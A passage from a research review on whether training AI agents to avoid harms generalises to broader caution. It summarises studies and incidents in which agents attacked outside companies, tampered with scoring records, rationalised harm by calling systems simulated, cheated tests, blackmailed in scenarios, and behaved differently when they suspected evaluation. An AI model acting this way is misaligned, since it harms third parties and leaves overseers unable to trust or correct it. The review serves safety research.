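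Part of the problem was how the agents wrote their notes. A separate model judged 93% of the notes broader than what the user had said. But the agents also overgeneralized when they had the original conversation instead of a note, with unsafe rates between 10% and 60%. In the shop, permission to delete one scratch file without asking could lead the agent to delete the old customer tables without testing the backup.

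The same study has a case that looks more like learning from a delayed harm. Users described setbacks caused by uncritical feedback, such as a failed exam or a report that someone had approved without checking. The agents' notes about these setbacks later made them far too critical of unrelated work. Opus 4.7 found false flaws in about 1% of sound arguments without the notes and about 60% with them. All five models tested also marked down correct mathematical proofs.

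Liang and colleagues changed only the agents' memory, so the rates they report don't predict what reinforcement would do. They also tested mostly Claude models, on scenarios designed to reveal this failure. Still, the results show that agents can badly misjudge the scope of a lesson, even when the lesson made sense where they learned it.

### What a penalty for lost addresses would teach

On the persona account, a lesson spreads when the trained act is evidence of the character of whoever performs it. Running a backup check fits a careful administrator, who would also worry about the quarterly statements, but it fits an employee who expects an inspection equally well. The framing of the task might affect which character training encourages. Instructions that focus on how the grader detects lost rows seem more likely to encourage the employee's character, while instructions about customers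 who depend on their records might encourage the administrator's.

Training on careful acts may also change a model's character less than training on reckless ones. Insecure code is unexpected from a helpful assistant, so it is strong evidence of some other character. If the model already acts as a careful assistant, rewarding a backup check would probably change its character little, because such an assistant would do the check anyway. Results on emergent misalignment could therefore lead researchers to overestimate how far narrow training in caution spreads.

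Leaving late harms unpenalized may teach the agent a bad lesson, not just fail to teach a good one. If the agent can see that the addresses are at risk, the speed bonus reinforces acting like a careless worker, which could weaken its caution about other harms too. If cues show which losses will be penalized, training could instead strengthen the character of someone who behaves well only under inspection.

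Developers could borrow the idea behind inoculation prompting. In tasks where late losses go unpunished, they could tell the agent that the database is a disposable practice copy, so that skipping the check would not reflect badly on the agent. They would have to make sure the agent didn't later treat a real shop's database as disposable. A safer option is to remove the speed bonus from those tasks, or have a reviewer deduct points for the skipped check.

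Varied training should help, although the kind of variety probably matters. Nadaf found that the same amount of bad data produced more broad misalignment when it covered four subjects instead of one, but two models trained on many different coding hacks showed little misconduct beyond hacking. Penalties for ten kinds of database error might therefore teach less general caution than penalties spread across databases, medical advice and payments. The training should include agentic tasks, since good behaviour learned in chat did not carry over to them in Anthropic's experiment. It should also vary the instructions, including some close to the model's default, so that the agent doesn't become careful in only one role. Many of the tasks should be harmless, such as deleting an empty test table, with a penalty for stalling.

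## Character training as a source of general caution

An agent that loses points for missing addresses has to infer what kind of worker its developers want. Character training leaves less to infer, because developers write a constitution setting out the values and traits they want and train the model toward it. If the persona account is right, character training should generalize more broadly than training on single acts. Dhoot and colleagues, whose risk-averse models learned from such a description, point out that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a character, while "whenever X, I do Y" is a rule for one situation.

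### From a written character to a trained one

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) took gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, through the usual stages. For the shop agent, those stages might look like this.

1. Constitution. The developer writes rules and, usually, reasons for them. One rule might be to protect records that other people rely on, whether or not anyone checks, because those people can't protect the records themselves.
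2. Documents. Another model writes thousands of articles, emails and stories about an AI with this character. The agent learns to predict their text, just as it learned from ordinary writing at the start of its training. Researchers call this midtraining or synthetic document fine-tuning.
3. Example answers. A model with the constitution in its instructions answers questions to which the rules apply. The developer discards any answers that break the rules and trains the agent to give the rest without seeing the constitution.
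4. Reinforcement. The agent answers new questions, and a judge (another language model) scores each answer against the constitution. The scores feed the same group-relative update that a penalty would.

Most of the experiments below use only some of these stages.

The documents and example answers could cover harms that no penalty can, because the harm doesn't have to happen first. A document can describe addresses that go missing in ten years as easily as addresses that go missing in ten minutes, or damage to an archive that no test reads. The agent earns no reward while it learns from this material, so it has no score to protect. It could still learn to talk like a careful administrator without acting like one. The reinforcement stage also makes it unclear again whether the agent cares about customers or wants the judge's approval.

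### Training on reasons at Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in invented scenarios. In the best-known one, an AI working as a company's agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and can blackmail him to prevent it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to fix the problem. They think the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas the model acted through tools in the scenarios. Without training for such situations, the model seems to have fallen back on how AIs behave in fiction and other text. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

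The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged results from three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training data | Approximate size | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss the ethics | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
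| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In both 30-million-token datasets, the model always turned down the chance to misbehave. When generating the answers for the second dataset, the researchers added instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI agent's role and to act openly, then removed them before training. The model behaved just as well in these answers but explained itself much more, and training on them reduced misconduct much further than training on the first dataset did.

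In the advice dataset, which looks less like the test, the user rather than the AI is tempted to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant only talks the problem through. Yet training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The resulting model also had the best score for overall misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, look a lot like specific avoidance. Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test, and it almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

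It is less certain that the reasons in the advice lowered the misconduct rate. Claude wrote the advice in several passes, and in the last one it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that pass, the misconduct rate was 19%. Rewriting adds reasons, but it can also change the recommendation, the tone and the amount of detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

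In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea on a much simpler habit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answers to math questions in a box, then asked it questions that weren't about math. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. With an unrelated opening sentence, which said that the question came from a larger set, the rate was still 62.5%. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. They can't explain why the sentence about the larger set raised the rate so much.

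Their animal welfare test is closer to the shop case because it kept the practical advice similar and changed the reasons given for it. Models trained on advice that mentioned the animals' suffering later showed more concern for animals than models trained on similar advice with ordinary practical reasons. A shop agent might likewise learn more from "check the backup, because customers will need these records" than from "check the backup, because rebuilding the tables is slow".

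Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to deal with blackmail. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character.

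### The same examples with different reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can influence how a model interprets ambiguous training, such as the penalties for missing addresses. They wanted to teach a model to prefer affordable products using only conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable products or for American ones.

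The researchers wrote one constitution that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by loyalty to America. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on documents about a different constitution, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

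This is the best evidence that character training could help with delayed harm. If the shop agent had already read that careful administrators protect records because people depend on them, it might interpret a penalty for failed label jobs as an example of that concern, which would also cover the quarterly statements. An agent that had mostly read about audits might draw the other conclusion from the same penalty.

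Li and colleagues then tried the method on scenarios like Anthropic's, in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee. Their constitution explained why fear of being switched off is a poor guide to action. The example answers came from short conversations without tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions |
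|---|---|---|
| None of the following | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example answers | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do equally well. This advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, and Qwen3-32B did about as well without any documents when given many examples with written reasoning.

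In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the basic effect in an invented world, where they trained models to assign crews to trading voyages. One group of models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work out fairly, and the other on documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. Both groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. The documents determined which rule the models learned from these examples. When the charter and the price pointed to different crews, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after the first set of documents and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the second.

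### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI's researchers found much less in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). They trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on about 230,000 documents in which AIs face a temptation and behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. They then trained all three copies to reason through math, coding and question-answering tasks, with no safety training.

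On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. The gap was smaller on questions OpenAI considered slightly further away. On most tests of open conversation, the copy that had read about good AIs scored about the same as the copy that had read about bad ones, and neither did worse than the third. On tasks where the model worked as an agent, the three average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI concludes that the effect fades with distance from the documents and that further reinforcement learning mattered more.

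OpenAI's results may conflict with those of Li and colleagues partly because of two differences in training. OpenAI's documents were stories about particular temptations rather than explanations of a constitution, and OpenAI did not follow them with example answers that put the character into practice. Li and colleagues found that documents alone did far less than documents with examples. The choice of test may matter too. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good-AI documents clearly beat its bad-AI documents, and the gains that both Anthropic and Li's team reported come largely from similar scenarios. Behavior in those scenarios may be unusually easy to change with documents about how an AI ought to behave.

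In another experiment, Baines and colleagues tested generalization more directly by checking whether models follow rules they have only read about. They divided the charter into seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, but the example answers required only five. Models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model.

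Even this overstates what description alone achieved, because some documents contained worked examples of the two clauses. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions. Developers have no worked examples of harms they haven't foreseen, so for those harms the smaller gains are the relevant ones.

The researchers also invented a dialect of Python with eight unusual rules, all described in documents, and fine-tuned models on solutions that used four of the rules. Models of every size tested then used those four more and the other four less. If caution works the same way, training the shop agent to check backups might weaken other precautions that it has only read about, such as telling the owner which programs still use the old tables. The comparison is loose, though, because these were rules of syntax rather than values.

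### When caution costs reward

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that training targeted harmlessness, in line with the constitution, whereas the shop's speed bonus works against the constitution.

Trained character can weaken even without such a push. De la Fuente and Conmy trained two of Li and colleagues' models further on harmless, unrelated answers. At the worst point, the model that had learned only from example answers lost 88% of its improvement on the misconduct scenarios, while the model that had also trained on documents lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

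In the trading experiment, training examples that directly opposed the learned behaviour weakened it more. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the charter and the price favoured different crews and the right answer was the cheapest crew. The largest model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In the reverse case, replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the charter cut the rate at which the profit-seeking model chose profit from 92% to 46%.

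The 164 conflicting examples could matter this much because the other 98% fitted both motives, so only those 164 gave the model evidence during fine-tuning about which motive to follow. The shop differs slightly because the earlier mixture of tasks gives the agent evidence on both sides. Baines and colleagues also tried a balanced version, with 10% of examples favouring each motive, and both the charter and the profit motive still weakened.

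The conflicting examples also made the model sensitive to price. Before that, it followed the charter even as the charter's crew became more expensive. Afterwards, it gave up the charter more readily as the extra cost rose. An agent affected in this way might still run a two-minute backup check but skip a twenty-minute one.

The documents helped less under reinforcement learning, even when the reward did not conflict with the charter. On another model, they raised charter-following by 34% when the model learned by copying ambiguous examples. When it learned from reward on the same kind of ambiguous task, without writing out its reasoning, the gain was only 8%, and it mostly chose the cheapest crew. Versions that reasoned first did somewhat better, but they sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew. This may be the study's most relevant result for in-episode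 penalties, but it comes from a single model, and the study mostly used one training run per condition.

### A character that survives in conversation

A developer might not notice that the character had weakened. Fine-tuning with the 2% of conflicting examples changed only which crews Baines and colleagues' model chose, while its knowledge of the charter and its stated preference for following rules over making a profit stayed the same.

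Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap in a 70-billion-parameter model. Inoculation prompting tells a model that cheating is acceptable. To prevent emergent misalignment, they put that message into about 56,000 documents and trained the model on them before it learned to cheat. The model adopted the belief by every measure they used. It defended the belief in debates and judged its own cheating less harshly.

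The model then learned to cheat through reinforcement, and it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had not read the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Inoculation prompting worked in the same set-up. In another experiment, the documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, and the model did take on those views after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

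That is mildly encouraging for caution. A model presumably already links skipped backup checks with carelessness, so documents that stress the link would not have to override anything it has learned. They might have to override something if the model had also learned that good engineers work fast and trust their tests. Either way, asking an agent whether it cares about the quarterly statements would show very little about whether it will protect them.

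### Reward for breaking the constitution

Khursheed and colleagues focused on the conflict between character and reward. Their constitutions had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six named cheeses, and favour America. The rule on evaluations forbids tailoring work to the blind spots of whatever checks it, even if nobody would notice. This is close to the rule the shop agent would need for the unread archive.

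The researchers then trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and evaluated them on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass. On one set of these tasks, the original gpt-oss-20b cheated 3% of the time before this training and 38% afterwards. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, at an average rate of 52% with one constitution and 13% with another.

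Continuing to reward the constitution didn't reduce cheating on code, but it did reduce cheating on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". Khursheed and colleagues mixed in questions scored by the constitution's judge, some of them about gaming a metric. The answers made up about a quarter of the text the model produced in each training step. Cheating rates on the writing tasks were 26% and 24%, compared with 37% when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead. The rule seems to have held best in tasks that looked like the judge's questions. Anthropic had the same problem with safety training based on chat.

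A second kind of reinforcement rewarded models for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. Character training slowed the learning, but by the end the character-trained models gave harmful answers about as often as the original model did after the same reinforcement. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned about as slowly, so that rule doesn't explain the delay.

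The character-trained models differed more in how they justified harmful answers. Before 92% of these answers, they reasoned that their rules did not cover the request. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all. The trained models apparently retained their rules but interpreted them narrowly. Khursheed and colleagues note that this reasoning is visible, so a monitor could look for it. After the coding reinforcement, however, automated monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's on one of two test sets.

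This kind of excuse would be easier to make when the harm is delayed. An agent pursuing the speed bonus can reason that somebody will surely test the backup before the quarter ends, or that a loss in three weeks is the shop's responsibility. Such claims are harder to dismiss than the claim that a plainly harmful request is harmless.

The reinforcement in this study was extreme, since the model could cheat on every coding task and half of the prompts in the second experiment included the disguise. Real training would contain far fewer opportunities to cheat, though Baines and colleagues' 2% result suggests that a small share can be enough if nothing else in training favours the character. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

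Some of the character did last. Training on disguised requests made the original model lie more on a test of honesty, but barely affected the character-trained models. The cheese preferences also mostly lasted. The preference for America often faded, even in unrelated training, although one of the constitutions presented it as the value behind all the other rules. In this case, at least, a narrow preference lasted better than a broad one, while general caution would need a broad preference to last.

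### Whether the reasons matter

Khursheed and colleagues compared three versions of their constitution. One listed the rules without reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one justified them by America's interests. The choice of version made little difference to misconduct, honesty or the excuses the models gave, before or after the opposing reinforcement.

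Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that reasons did help. They took five rules and added either an explanation of the values behind them or a longer list of detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct. On Qwen2.5-32B, models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted their own policies to excuse harm in 20% of cases. The rate was 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

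| Study | Model | Where the reasons appeared | Conduct tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Example answers | Blackmail, sabotage, framing |
| Li and colleagues | Two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters | Constitution and the training material based on it | Leaking data, endangering staff |
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Constitution and the training material based on it | Cheating on code, harmful requests, lying and others |

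Opposing reward can't explain the whole disagreement, because Khursheed and colleagues saw little difference between their constitutions even before they applied that reward. The reason they gave the model for avoiding harm may also have contributed. It was mainly that the world has to trust American AI, which is largely a concern about reputation. That gives an agent less reason to protect an archive if it thinks nobody will ever trace the loss. Concern for the people harmed might work better as a reason, but the study didn't test this.

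The study also had limited power to find a difference. Each constitution went through character training only once, and the opposing reinforcement varied a lot between runs. The cheating rate was 52% for the version with assigned rules and 13% for the version with American interests. Khursheed and colleagues attribute this gap to variation between runs, which is reasonable with about three runs each. But if a gap that large could be noise, the experiment can't rule out a useful effect.

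In Kutasov and colleagues' data, the reasons appeared in the model's own answers, so the model practised weighing decisions instead of just reading why a rule exists. Their finding could hold even if explanations in a constitution made no difference.

Reasons therefore seem most useful when the rest of training doesn't determine the motive, as with the cheeses. No study here shows that they preserve a motive that reduces reward. In the shop, character training would probably do more to encourage quick precautions, such as choosing a private folder, than to encourage the twenty-minute backup check.

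### Wrongs in plain sight

None of these tests measures whether a model can predict delayed harm. In the blackmail scenario, the blackmail is obviously wrong, and the model only has to refuse to do it. A model that cheats on a coding test likewise has recognized, or could easily recognize, that it hasn't solved the problem. The shop agent, however, would first have to detect that a program due to run in three weeks still reads the old tables.

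OpenAI's study includes the closest thing to a test of foresight, a set of difficult questions in fields such as health, engineering and law. Answers are graded on concern for long-term outcomes together with other good qualities. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs scored higher than the model trained on text about good ones, and OpenAI can't explain why. Because the test combines these qualities and grades only what a model writes in conversation, it wouldn't show whether an agent stops to check a backup.

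Character training could still improve an agent's foresight indirectly. A careful database administrator habitually asks who else uses a table before deleting it, and an agent that had taken on that character might do the same. It would then discover some harms that nobody foresaw when writing the constitution. To test this, researchers would have to give the agent a task containing a danger that it could discover but that the instructions don't hint at.

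## What agents did in deployment and in developers' tests

Models that developers release or test have usually been through several of the kinds of training described so far, and developers rarely publish which harms they penalized. A model's conduct can therefore show how much caution its training produced as a whole, but not what any one penalty taught it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported tests in which their models had attacked real companies.

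An agent can do harm for different reasons. The shop agent might delete the old tables because it didn't consider the quarterly statements, or because it considered them but gave finishing the task higher priority. It might also decide that the loss doesn't count, perhaps because it thinks the shop is a simulation. Khursheed and colleagues' models similarly reasoned that their rules didn't cover a harmful request.

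The victims' losses did not lower the agents' scores in these tests, so the incidents are relevant to harms that a grader can't see. They are much less informative about delayed harms, because most of the damage came quickly.

### An attack that the agents knew was out of scope

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the test's scorer worked.

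The agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Most of the others seem to have foreseen the harm and discounted it, although they could have recognized that the attack was wrong without thinking through its effects on the victim.

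The agents were much more careful about the scorer. Within hours they worked out how to generate valid flags without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags, and at least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. About 7% succeeded in faking some of the recorded output, though only in small trials. The expected check strongly affected the agents' behaviour, but many tried to hide the shortcut instead of giving it up.

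One agent considered tampering with the scoring process just before it submitted its work. It estimated that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of spoiling its own result, so it dropped the plan. The agent weighed the risk and held back, as a cautious agent should, but it did so to avoid failing its task.

Other agents risked their own scores to help the group. Some left scripts that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, and one called this altruistic because it would never see the result. These agents evidently gave weight to events after their runs. This fits the wider reward-seeking motive described earlier, in which an agent also cares about the reward of other copies, but it could equally be a habit of cooperation. OpenAI believes that training its models to work together through an official tool also taught them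 to collaborate through unofficial channels.

A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Breaking a system could prevent an agent from exploring it further, so an agent may take this sort of care without any concern for the owner.

### Overreach that earned reward

The attack is hard to treat as a case of learned caution failing to generalize, because OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for bypassing restrictions. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface couldn't do that. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded.

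OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs behind the models involved. Probing of systems outside the task's bounds also increased during a run that contributed to the main model. This resembles the late-loss tasks in the shop, where the grade reflects the benefit of a shortcut but none of the damage.

The problem was worse on tasks that the agents couldn't finish properly. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. An agent could therefore look restrained on ordinary tasks but become reckless when it has no permitted way to succeed.

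In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. The models could evidently stay within bounds but did not reliably do so by default. The Codex prompt explicitly encourages this restraint, so the result shows that the models follow a stated limit but gives little evidence that they would recognize an unstated one.

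### Real systems taken for simulations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. In each test, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

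| Model | What it appeared to believe | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but this internet was simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
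| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Tried to abandon the task, then broke into an outside machine and read someone's personal information |

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three cases mostly to the faulty set-up. By that account, the models did not foresee real harm because they had been misinformed. In September, after replaying the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It acknowledged relying too heavily on what the models said they believed.

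After an incident involving Mythos 5, researchers showed other copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of cases. It could recognize the evidence but seldom did so while pursuing the task.

In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model committed to publishing the package, adding clues that the internet was real. The clues raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It stopped using that route only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

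Mythos 5 held back when it was certain that the harm would be real, but it gave little weight to the mere possibility of real harm. When asked once, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%. An agent that valued the flag at 1 and an attack on a real company at −20 would stop whenever the chance was above 5%, so even modest concern for outsiders would have made this a close decision. Across many such exchanges, when challenged, the model claimed certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

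Mythos 5 therefore seems to have predicted the harm but concluded that it didn't count, through reasoning biased toward whatever let it continue. It is less clear whether the model recognized its error without saying so. Measurements of its internal activity gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic regards as inconclusive.

False information about internet access can't explain everything Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

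Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, so further evidence of this made almost no difference. It acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays. When the researchers added a notice that access was forbidden, the rate fell to about 23%, and nearly all of those actions only read data. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. When asked who had granted it permission, the model conceded every time that it had none, but it raised the question of ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. Like the shop agent that never asks which programs read a table, it failed to apply a concern it already had, which could have restrained it.

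The internal research model stopped on its own, which Anthropic at first presented as an encouraging sign. But in replays from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, it might never stop. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always took it within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone, so some of its recklessness evidently came from having no acceptable way to fail.

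### Reckless actions in later tests

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, had already described milder cases. One model justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another used a reckless method to search for users' credentials. After the incidents, Anthropic built two simulated tests to measure such behaviour. In one, models could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. In the other, models doing ordinary software, data or server work couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

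| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two measures rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. Sonnet 4.6 had the worst record on sandboxes but a fairly ordinary one on hacking. This difference is some evidence against the idea that training produces a single trait of caution.

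The absolute rates are less informative, because another AI system ran each scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The real incidents were also highly unusual. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four, all of which occurred in exercises where the model was told to attack something. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, and Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the message board. None of these figures can be used to estimate how often an agent doing a customer's database migration would cause harm.

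A third simulated test copied parts of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. This agrees with MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that rewarded cheating can spread to sabotage.

### Suspecting a test, or doubting the harm

A model may behave well because it thinks someone is judging it. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to reason from written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

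That is a large improvement on new cases, but the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. When Schoen and colleagues manipulated this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they suspected a test than if they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that this suspicion explained part of the fall in covert actions, and they didn't establish how much.

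Anthropic's models seemed to show the reverse effect. In every severely harmful run of the simulated hacking exercises, the model had described some part of the situation as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after describing the whole environment as simulated.

The two results are compatible. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it expects a grader to look for misconduct, or hold back less because it thinks the victims are imaginary. A test of general caution would need the model to believe both that the harm is real and that nobody will score its behavior. The newer Claude models were correct that their environments were simulated, so their results don't show what they would do to a real company.

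Training may encourage models to assume that their actions have no real consequences, because most training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on these grounds. In one case, it used the fact that it was in a sandbox to justify paying for a ticket with a colleague's card. The same habit would be dangerous on a live system.

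Mythos 5's training episodes provide more direct evidence of attention to the grader. A classifier flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of them, depending on the training stage, because the model had recognized a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, it argued that the tests wouldn't check. For example, it decided that restarting a program was technically a violation, but that only the final state of a file would affect the grade. The flagged episodes were a small minority and did not become more common over training, so Anthropic doubts that training directly encouraged them.

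### Rewarding models for stopping

Neither company compared the models in these incidents with versions not trained against harm, so nobody knows how much worse the models might have behaved without that training. Anthropic did run one useful comparison. It had built training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

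Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a broader set of such tasks. It then tested the copy on 12 separate scenarios, such as one that tempted the model to publish a malicious package. A grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average score was about 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy trained on the extra tasks.

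This suggests that rewarding a model for stopping within an episode can improve its reasoning about harms outside the training tasks. But the measure was the quality of the reasoning, not the harm done. A model that had learned to recognize impossible tasks and expect credit for giving up on them might also improve on this measure.

Over-caution influenced which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company had trained one version with early forms of these tasks and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. At the time, its alignment tests had shown only a small difference between the versions, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake and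 no longer thinks they were a major cause of the laziness.
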